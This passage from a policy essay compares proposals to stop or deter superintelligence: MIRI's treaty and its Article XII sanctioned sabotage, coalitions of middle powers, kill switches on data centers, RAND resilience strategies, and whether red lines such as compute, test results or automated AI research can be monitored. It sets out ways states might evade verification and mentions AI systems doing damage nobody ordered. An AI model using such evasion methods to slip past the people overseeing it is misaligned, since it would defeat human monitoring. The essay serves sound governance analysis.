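4. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the United States give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the agreement terms Protective Actions.

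The drafters set short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before acting alone.

Article XII allows any member state to take Protective Actions against another member, a non-member or a private group if it has credible evidence that the target is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to start. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy AI hardware and disable the facilities that directly support it.

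The state using force may not annex territory, overthrow the government or take resources, and it must spare civilians and essential services where the mission allows. It must publish its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ended, or once the target has verifiably handed over or destroyed the chips. All members agree in advance not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate for it. The Council reviews each action and can penalize a state that misused the article.

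Article XII calls such action pre-emptive and justifies it under the UN Charter's right of self-defense, a contentious legal basis. Much of it would be preventive instead, because a training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely to be close to producing superintelligence.

The procedure is weakest in a dispute between the United States and China, where the stakes are highest. At first they would be the only members of the Council, which decides unanimously, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, a finding that it had cheated, or a ruling that it had misused force. However, Article XII does not require the Council's permission for an attack. If Washington refused an inspection, Beijing could still decide that its own evidence was credible and act. The last resort between the two countries is therefore much the same mutual threat as in MAIM, although they would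 have agreed on the red line and would have several chances to settle the matter first. They could act together against any other country.

### The treaty draft published with the book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits and nearly the same Article XII, but gives authority to a new International Superintelligence Agency with a much broader council.

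| | MIRI agreement | Book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The US and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Ordinary decisions | Unanimous | Majority |
| Challenge inspections | Unanimous | Majority |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval from both US and Chinese inspectors | Automatic approval if the agency does not respond within 30 days |
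| Amendments | Consensus of the council | Acceptance by every member state |

Under the book's draft, a majority of the council could send inspectors into a data center in the United States even if the US government objected. Removing the veto would make it harder to persuade the countries that matter most to join, because the permanent members of the Security Council have a veto there and would not have one here. Scher and colleagues kept their council small because power over AI lies mostly with two states and a small group can change the rules quickly.

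The book's draft also addresses how to prove that someone is trying to build superintelligence, a question that could prevent enforcement. It presumes this intent whenever a project exceeds the training limits without authorization, so a state would only have to show how much compute the developers had used.

### Why a published rule might make force rarer

Scher and colleagues put the threat of force in writing, though similar agreements often leave it unstated, because they think it deters better when everyone understands it and because a written rule can limit its use. MIRI adds that governments frightened enough of superintelligence may attack with or without a treaty. An agreement at least gives them inspections, a complaints procedure and sanctions to try first.

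This argument is good, though limited. A limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP is much easier to communicate than a warning against destabilizing bids for dominance. The threat is also more believable when the states making it have stopped their own projects, since they would be unlikely to make that sacrifice unless they were afraid. A state can also give in more easily when its rival has already stopped.

The agreement should also make attacks more effective, because large clusters would sit in declared buildings that inspectors had visited, and an offender could not easily buy replacements for the chips it lost. Abecassis, one of the agreement's authors, doubts that sabotage under MAIM would do more than delay a project.

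But the chips would still exist, so a member that broke out of the agreement could start training at once, leaving the others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain that makes them. They decided against dismantling them so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely instead on strong verification and a firm will to enforce the rules.

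They also concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI, everyone would forgo the benefits of better models, inspections could leak secrets, and a government could misuse the monitoring to control its own people. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

A government that regretted joining would find it hard to leave. It could withdraw with 12 months' notice (the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days), but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterward, other states could still attack it if it worked toward superintelligence. One of the drafters has admitted having little confidence in these particular terms. They make sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, but a government that doubts this would have good reason not to sign.

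### A coalition of rivals

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why the United States and China might sign the agreement by comparing it to a military alliance between enemies who face a worse threat. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, the Western powers joined with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. On this view, Washington and Beijing could sign without trusting or liking each other, as long as they feared superintelligence more than they feared each other.

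MIRI admits that the analogy is imperfect. Persia and Germany were visible enemies with armies, while superintelligence does not exist yet, and the companies trying to build it are based in the countries that would have to stop them. The allies of 1941 also had no hope of profiting from a German victory. Aaron Scher raises a similar difficulty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about treaty precedents. People widely regard chemical and nuclear weapons as dangerous, but many see AI mainly as an opportunity. He notes that the market for the ozone-destroying chemicals the Montreal Protocol banned was worth about $10 billion, while investors valued Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. Market sales and share value are different measures, but the gap is large enough to support his point.

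MIRI writes that coalitions like wartime alliances exist to defeat threats rather than deter them, and that some powerful actors will want the prize too much for any threat to stop them. The coalition would have to make it impossible for these actors to build superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that clear rules will make force almost unnecessary. If some governments or companies cannot be deterred, the coalition would have to carry out its threats against them unless it could first deprive them of the means to build superintelligence.

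MIRI's plan for countries that stay outside the agreement relies mostly on doing that. These countries matter because they could catch up with those that pause. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next contender might need a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the rule elsewhere.

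MIRI would begin with inducements. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for harmless purposes, and rich members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would refuse to buy their AI services. The supply chain makes it feasible to cut off chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced equipment for printing their circuits. If China and the allies of the United States joined, an outsider could hardly produce modern AI chips, and its existing ones would wear out.

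If an outsider worked toward superintelligence anyway, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. It would also threaten to arrest researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work.

MIRI concedes that this could fail. A few leading researchers who emigrated could greatly help a rogue program. Years of work on algorithms might eventually make up for a shortage of chips. A state that thought it could finish before anyone stopped it might rush to build superintelligence, and coalition members who doubted that sabotage would work might then leave the agreement and join the race. The plan is strongest against countries with few chips and weakest if the United States or China refuses to join.

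### An agreement without the superpowers

Another proposal starts from that refusal. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI automates the main steps of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Middle powers, which cannot compete at the frontier, would then have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respected their sovereignty after it won. The same team later designed an agreement under which these countries would jointly deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

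Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on a series of red lines, each with its own penalty. As a country's research became more dangerous, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off from their economies altogether. In the most extreme cases, the agreement would treat AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so members could claim a right to use force in self-defense.

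All members would take each step together, which would make the response more predictable and spread any retaliation among them. The agreement would take effect only when its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population, so that early signatories would not provoke a superpower before they had any leverage. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow. The designers hope that one superpower would eventually join to put pressure on the other, and that both would end up under a verification system like MIRI's.

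The middle powers have leverage over the supply of AI chips. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three main producers of the fast memory that AI chips need are South Korean. But these countries also depend on the superpowers, and critics object that Washington or Beijing could pressure them one at a time. The United States could offer one government a trade deal and threaten to withdraw military protection from another. Taiwan, which depends on American help to deter a Chinese invasion, would find it very hard to refuse.

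The designers accept that defection by members is a serious problem that their first version did not address. They suggest heavy penalties, but governments under the same pressure would have to enforce them, so penalties alone cannot solve the problem. The designers put more weight on conviction. A government that joined for commercial reasons might be easy to buy off, but they think it would be hard to tempt one whose leaders believed that even a successful American superintelligence would end their state. The proposal therefore depends on persuading many governments of something that few of them appear to believe now.

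Critics also object that if leaders in Washington or Beijing thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. The designers agree, which is why they include the right of self-defense. Economic pressure might slow a superpower enough for the middle powers to prepare a military threat, which one designer thinks would have a good chance of working. The same designer would be surprised if the coalition never had to carry out any of its penalties. A few middle powers have nuclear weapons, but attacking American or Chinese data centers would be an enormous risk for any of them, so the threat would be hard to believe.

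### Data centers that others could destroy

Middle powers might do better to bargain for the ability to shut down a superpower's AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines a deal in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to its best models. They would worry that the United States might break its promise once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. Forethought suggests they demand kill switches on American data centers, so they could destroy the machines if the United States cut off their access. It credits the AI Futures Project with this idea and with the related idea of building the data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

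Washington would make its promise believable by giving up the ability to break the deal safely, and its partners could then keep sending chips with less risk. Forethought is discussing access to AI, but a state could use the same method to back a promise to stay below a ceiling.

States can already attack data centers without a kill switch. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted a facility in Bahrain because it supported American military operations. A kill switch would spare the middle powers from having to get through American defenses, which superintelligence might greatly improve. But a hacker might trigger it, or an ally might use it in an unrelated quarrel.

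Timing is also a problem. The middle powers have the most bargaining power while the United States still needs their chips, and Forethought warns that this power will shrink as the United States pulls further ahead. Yet Forethought expects kill switches to become a realistic demand only late, after governments have fully grasped what superintelligence would mean.

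## Resilience and assurances in place of threats

Some strategists want states to prepare for whatever rivals' AI projects produce instead of threatening those projects. Michael Mazarr calls his version of this approach Resilient Equilibrium in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. He and two RAND colleagues had already argued that MAIM's threats are not credible and would leave both sides ready to attack at little provocation. He now adds that MAIM addresses the wrong danger, because he doubts that any state will get the chance to seize dominance in one leap.

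### A gradual and uneven path

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small advances, probably over a longer period than some of its advocates suggest, and to reach some fields well before others. He doubts that even a superintelligent AI would bring proportionate gains in biology or strategic decision-making, because both involve so many interacting causes and so much chance. Where AI does help a lot, people still have to validate its discoveries and manufacture its inventions. An AI might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but an army would need years to test it, build it and train crews, and a rival would see much of this work. Mazarr also thinks developers will need new methods beyond today's language models, which makes uneven progress even more likely.

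If he is right, governments will face a growing number of separate harms rather than a single day on which they must strike or submit. A small group might make a pathogen, criminals might use AI to attack a power grid, or an AI system might do damage that nobody ordered. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power, so destroying Chinese data centers would do little to stop them. Hendrycks and his coauthors partly agree, and rely on nonproliferation, such as controls on advanced chips, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

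Mazarr's argument also depends on nuclear deterrence surviving, since a state that could disarm its rivals would hardly need any other advantage. James Fearon argues that deterrence would survive in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy practically all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop practically all of those launched. Destroying them involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The rival could also add decoys and hidden warheads, and Fearon passes on a suggestion to keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He thinks a perfect defense is even less likely, because a bomb can also arrive by smuggler or underwater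 drone.

Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, even though its economy is minuscule next to America's. He argues that an AI-driven boom would likewise not let the United States conquer China, so governments have less reason to take extreme measures over who gets AGI first. He acknowledges that AGI could make a first strike somewhat more promising than it is now, and that the countermeasures would carry their own risks.

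Mazarr admits that leaders who expected a sudden and decisive advantage might attack even if no such advantage was coming. He sees little sign of that expectation so far. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

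### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's strategy begins with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, which Washington could make official doctrine. Washington would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others, and the two countries could work together against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr doesn't expect promises alone to have much effect, because the two governments trust each other too little.

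The second element is intelligence. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, notice misuse and loss of control early, and identify who is behind an attack. He expects this knowledge to become more important than reports on rival armed forces. The third element is continued investment in AI and its applications, so that the country never falls far enough behind to consider desperate action.

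Mazarr's proposal centers on resilience. He would hide some AI infrastructure, disperse, harden and actively defend it, and build in spare capacity, so that nobody could knock it out in a first strike. The rest of society would prepare too, with far better cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans and practice at running essential services when systems are partly down.

He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear stability. In his view, the Cold War never became open war between the two sides because neither could launch a first strike and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes first strikes standing policy. He wants the United States to keep enough means of retaliation that no one could expect to get away with an attack aided by superintelligence.

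This is a fair description of MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja would hardly dispute it. But each side can find support in the Cold War. Protecting a data center makes everyone calmer if it is like a missile submarine, which a state needs to retaliate, but has the opposite effect if it is more like the missile defenses that the superpowers agreed to limit. A frontier data center could be either, because it could run cyber defenses one month and train a superintelligence the next.

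### The AGI Rideout strategy

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A secure nuclear force can ride out an attack, and they want the United States to be able to ride out the transition to AGI in a similar way. It would make its AI ecosystem resilient enough that an attack could not cripple it, and develop ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons that rivals may field. The strategy aims to deter only armed aggression, so a rival could train any model it liked without provoking an American attack.

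*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the paper on the blog No News Is Not Good News, lists the measures. The government would harden infrastructure, spread it over more sites, add redundancy and protect key personnel. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would look for destabilizing military applications, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would help the country respond faster.

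Frelinger and Mueller oppose an all-out race because they think it is itself a serious danger. According to the review, they see racing as a bet that the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack in the meantime, the lead lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If these five outcomes were independent and each had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about one in three.

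They do not want to restrict AI either. Their strategy is meant to avert disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible open to the country, which a bet on slow progress would not do. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise wants resilience and risk management at the core of a competitive AI strategy.

The reviewer doubts that all this would take as few resources as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, since engineers who fortify data centers are unavailable for other work. The reviewer also thinks the two researchers seem to contradict themselves when they criticize MAIM for assuming that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet rely on spies to notice dangerous applications in time. This objection is much weaker for missiles and drones, which a military has to test and deploy where others can watch, than for cyberweapons,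 which may stay invisible until someone uses them.

### Hardening to protect a lead

The same preparations appeal to people who do want the United States to stay ahead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the economics blog Noahpinion, calls for resilience and verification as well as a longer American lead over China. The lead is meant to allow more time for managing risks and to give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

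Delaney works out what each camp should do, depending on whether it would rather have MAIM or an American race to superintelligence:

| | To make MAIM work | To let the US race |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Build them in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity | Harden them in advance and invest in distributed training |
| China's fears | Make Beijing more worried about a race | Convince Beijing that the US will not crush it |
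| Attacks | Plan how to halt a rival's project | Promise severe retaliation for any attack on American projects |

Distributed training splits one training run among many sites, so an attacker cannot stop it by destroying a single building. Companies still concentrate their chips, but *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and distributed computing will eventually let developers go beyond the current frontier without big data centers.

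Hardening makes an attack less likely to succeed, and the promise of retaliation makes a rival less willing to try one. Together they can greatly weaken MAIM. Suppose the US government estimates a 95 percent chance that China would attack its project and a 95 percent chance that an attack would end it. The overall risk to the project is then about 90 percent, just enough to deter a government that values success at ten times the cost of trying. If these measures reduce both figures to 70 percent, the overall risk falls to 49 percent, and racing is well worth the cost.

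A government therefore can't follow both columns. The right-hand column contradicts MAIM's advice to stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. The anonymous reviewer thinks Chinese leaders could interpret American fortifications as preparations to break out, whatever Washington said about its intentions.

The warning is more convincing about secrecy than about hardening, since inspectors can visit a hardened data center as long as they know where it is. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage argues that the United States and China may both be better off if each has robust security, even against the other, much as each would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded. He wants governments to adopt common security standards and verify that all sides follow them.

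Mazarr's plan to hide and disperse infrastructure is harder to defend on these grounds. It conflicts with his second element, because if China took the same advice, the United States would know much less about Chinese AI.

### Enforcing a ceiling without force

Neither Mazarr nor Frelinger and Mueller offer a way to enforce a ceiling. Mazarr's pledge would rule out attacks on AI projects, so a state that rushed toward superintelligence would not have to fear sabotage. These proposals offer very little to someone who thinks that any superintelligence built soon would kill everyone. Stronger American data centers would not help if a Chinese or American laboratory lost control of its AI.

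A government that pledged not to attack could still use sanctions, export controls and inspections. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a newer RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", which is meant to keep American options open while much about AI is uncertain. The strategy includes plans for responding to crises and technology to verify possible agreements. A government that followed it could still decide on a ceiling later, and would have some of the tools to check compliance.

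A ceiling might also be less necessary if states could prove that their AI would not endanger others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers mechanisms built into AI chips that states could use to guarantee that AI development will leave the balance of power roughly as it is. A more modest guarantee would let the balance shift but rule out AI work that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. Delaney suggests that the United States give its models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and also require them to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule.

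Both ideas have to keep working once the state that made the promise is too strong for anyone to punish. A state with superintelligence might make new chips without the mechanism, or find a way around its own models' rules. Delaney also doubts that the United States would accept such tight constraints. He notes that crushing China could bring significant losses even for a state sure of winning, which gives Beijing some reason for hope but little guarantee.

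AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends keeping AI projects open and vulnerable, nearly the reverse of hiding and hardening them. Humanity would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, while states deliberately entered a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The aim, which Mazarr shares, is to prevent anyone from getting far ahead.

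### If progress is sudden

Mazarr concedes that his analysis could change if there were a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence. The reviewer at No News Is Not Good News makes the same objection to Rideout, arguing that a resilient country might only postpone its defeat if AI began to improve itself at machine speed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why the usual logic of retaliation might fail in such a race. Let V be what an aggressor gains by winning, D the cost of a disaster, and π the chance that a nuclear first strike succeeds. In simplified form, the strike pays only if

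πV > (1 − π)D

A larger D makes the strike less attractive, and so does a secure second strike, because it brings π close to zero. In the paper's model of the AGI race, even an enormous D gives no state a reason to wait. The rival goes ahead anyway, so the expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state races or waits. But the model assumes that whoever comes second is left with almost nothing, which Fearon denies for states with nuclear weapons.

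Sudden progress would not necessarily favor MAIM, however. Delaney explains that a very fast AI takeoff may catch a rival unawares, while in a slow enough one the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. Sabotage is most useful in between, when the takeoff lasts months to years. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections of an intelligence recursion fall in this range.

Smooth progress can also be too fast for Mazarr's strategy. Suppose China is six months behind and research in both countries speeds up tenfold. China is still six months behind, but that gap now contains advances that would have taken five years at the old pace. A paper by OpenAI imagines a century of military science every decade and considers the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build. Before the last one was first deployed, science would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise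 expected when that submarine retired. A navy that plans decades ahead could not keep up, even if progress came without a sudden leap.

The evidence from 2026 supports Mazarr's claims about the unevenness of AI progress better than his claims about its pace. In 2025 Brundage predicted that AI would probably be superhuman at almost all of coding and mathematics by the end of that year, and better and cheaper than people at nearly all valuable computer work by the end of 2027. His first forecast was early, but AI has since improved quickly in both fields. The podcaster Rob Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence of acceleration and found it impressive but less decisive than it first looks, because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by letting AI managers run a real café and a shop, handling staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin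 considers the nature of the gap one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

Turning an invention into a working weapon takes a lot of this messy work, which should slow any military advantage, as Mazarr expects. Much of AI research, by contrast, consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. Amodei, who heads a leading laboratory, has proposed a waiting period before a new model may help improve the next one, which suggests that he takes rapid self-improvement seriously. Uneven progress offers less safety if AI research is among the first fields to speed up, because it could then speed up the others.

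## Whether a breach can be defined and detected in time

Suppose a laboratory hands its research over to AI in stages. At first AI does 30 percent of the work that people used to do, then 60 percent, then 95 percent. If AI does its share in almost no time, the laboratory's speed compared with its old pace is

speed = 1 ÷ (1 − automated share)

If automated work took no time, AI research would go 1.4 times as fast with 30 percent of the work automated, 2.5 times as fast with 60 percent and 20 times as fast with 95 percent. These figures overstate the gain, because AI takes time to work and experiments still need chips. But a red line is hard to place because most of the acceleration comes from the last few steps of automation, which look much like the earlier ones from outside.

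If superintelligence were five years away at the old pace, it would be two years away at 60 percent automation and three months away at 95 percent. A rival that wants to stop the project needs a red line that the laboratory would cross while there is still time to act, and a way to detect the crossing.

### Training compute

Outsiders can partly observe a large training run, because it needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, with power, cooling and fast connections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers monitoring training compute defensible for now, because the evidence can appear before developers finish the model. A satellite can find the building, but a foreign government needs logs, inspectors or a spy to learn what the chips are computing.

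Recent models make a ceiling on training compute less useful. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. At their rated speed, 13,000 H100 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in three months, and a state could spread them over thirteen sites with 1,000 chips each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that, as distributed training improves, even data centers with hundreds or a few thousand chips may need monitoring.

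A developer can also stop just below the limit and improve the model afterwards. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer, without another training run. The laboratory in the example might cross a compute line when it trains the model it will use, before AI does 30 percent of its research. It could then reach 95 percent by running more copies with better software, without crossing the line again.

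*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes tracking what companies use their chips for. Each company would log its workloads, including automated research as well as training, and publish the share that goes into making AI more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share is 66 percent at a company going full speed and 20 percent at one that has slowed down. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

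### Test results

A test can measure something closer to what governments fear, such as whether a model can do a week of AI research on its own. But outsiders learn the result only if they run the test themselves or trust whoever did.

The result also depends on how much computation the tester lets the model use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how long tasks take people with how much computation AI agents need to solve them, using 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. Tasks that take people longer require more computation, so a tester with a fixed limit reaches it on the longest tasks first and may underestimate the model. A laboratory that wanted its results to stay under a red line could therefore set a low limit.

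OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Each company already tracks this loss, but it leaves out what a model learns later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index.

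In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that companies also divide text into different units, so the raw numbers aren't comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome a limit on loss but think that companies could game it and that other ways of slowing down are better.

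In MIRI's essay, Abecassis raises a problem for any capability limit. AI abilities advance broadly, so a company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it intends to. A limit that kept AI out of research would have to restrict ordinary coding models too. Abilities can also grow after a test, through further training or better software around the model.

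The laboratory in the example might fail such a test at 30 percent automation or at 60, depending on the tasks. Its own staff would know first, and they might dispute what the result means. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects companies to rewrite their own risk thresholds when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. A foreign rival would be less willing to excuse the crossing.

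### An intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja count only fully autonomous research as a recursion, so a laboratory that has automated 95 percent of its research has not started one, though it may be working 20 times as fast as before. A laboratory could also keep a few people to approve the AI's decisions and deny that the research was autonomous.

The automated share is hard to measure. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code written by Claude had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent, because progress also depends on other work, compute and data. A company could therefore truthfully report either a figure that sounds alarming or one that sounds harmless.

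The best evidence on who could detect a breach comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually good access to the company, but much of the evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign intelligence service, even with an agent inside the company, will probably find such an assessment harder than these invited experts did.

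Staff surveys are not conclusive. Anthropic used one in its February risk report, but METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR also thought the report had missed the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

Better measurements are possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company. For now, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies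 choose to release.

### Chip production and concentration

Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Foreign governments can monitor either one much more easily. The laboratory would cross such a line perhaps years before AI did 30 percent of its research, and its suppliers, its power company and foreign governments with satellites would all have some evidence of it.

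Chips have many uses, so a limit on large clusters has the drawback of affecting many owners who are not training frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

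The American think tank NIPP (2026) goes further and calls it a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over its inputs. This is a good argument against counting AI systems, but a weaker one against counting chips, which are one of those inputs. However, a chip count would not show what the chips were being used for.

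Delaney points out that a state could add compute gradually, so that no single increase gave its rival a reason to act. Abecassis calls such tactics "salami slicing". They work best against a vague limit. If two states have agreed on a limit of 100,000 chips and inspectors find 110,000, the breach is clear however slowly the extra chips arrived. A state that wanted to cheat would do better to hide them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking building plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear plants, to look for rooms that could hold undeclared clusters.

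| Red line | When the laboratory crosses it | Who could know | How to evade it in small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip concentration | Before 30 percent | Suppliers, power companies, foreign satellites | Add chips gradually |
| Training compute | Before 30 percent, or never | The laboratory, and anyone with reliable logs | Split the run, or improve the model later |
| Test result | Perhaps 30 to 60 percent | Whoever runs the test | Test cheaply, or rewrite the threshold |
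| Intelligence recursion | After 95 percent | A few insiders | Keep people nominally in charge |

The limits that are easiest to monitor are crossed well before a project becomes dangerous, so a government that enforces one has to threaten projects that may be harmless. If it instead waits until AI begins to improve itself recursively, it may find out too late.

### How much warning a recursion would give

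Abecassis thinks a red line at recursion leaves almost no room for error. Letting AI write software on its own is acceptable today, but the step from there to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be short, so rivals would have to watch more closely and respond faster than seems practical.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the recursion lasting months to years, which leaves plenty of time for sabotage. In the example, the rival does have plenty of time if it notices at 60 percent. But if it notices at 95 percent and needs six weeks to be sure, half of its three months will have passed before it makes any decision.

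The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a state would notice a breach in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that intelligence agencies may watch chips and data centers, which are visible, and miss progress that comes from new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute also warns that great powers may not recognize the threshold of superintelligence before a rival reaches it.

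Arnold adds that agencies would have to track many laboratories at once, some with several sites, and that a government might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. A rival that misses a breakthrough may be too late to respond, while one that mistakes a national cloud service for a bid for dominance may attack without cause.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion turns out to be too late a line, the inspections they propose would help states enforce earlier ones. This concedes much of Abecassis's case, since he also wants earlier lines. They still disagree about whether states can start with a threat about recursion and then move to earlier lines.

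### Lines that are deliberately vague

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also still constrain people. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has defined what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

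In each of these cases, the act is easy to see, whether it is a power cut or an aircraft on radar, so the only doubt is how the other side will respond. With automated research, the rival may not know that anything has happened.

A vague ceiling also gives a developer a reason to keep going in small steps. The developer might accept a 5 percent chance that its next step will bring sabotage, although twenty such steps carry a 64 percent chance of sabotage at some point. A cautious government would consider the total risk, but one that decides on each step separately, and concludes after every month without sabotage that the ceiling must be higher, would not be deterred.

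Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line can be too vague, and say that a rival threatened with sabotage over "AGI" would not know what to avoid. Diplomatic language could make this worse. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence". A warning against building superintelligence would now have to define the term before anyone in Beijing could act on it.

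Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, limited sabotage to make the line clear if talks fail to, and Delaney thinks this would leave time to negotiate. But the sabotage would come only after the laboratory had crossed the line, when the aim would be to compel it to stop rather than to deter it from crossing.

### Threats that depend on inspections

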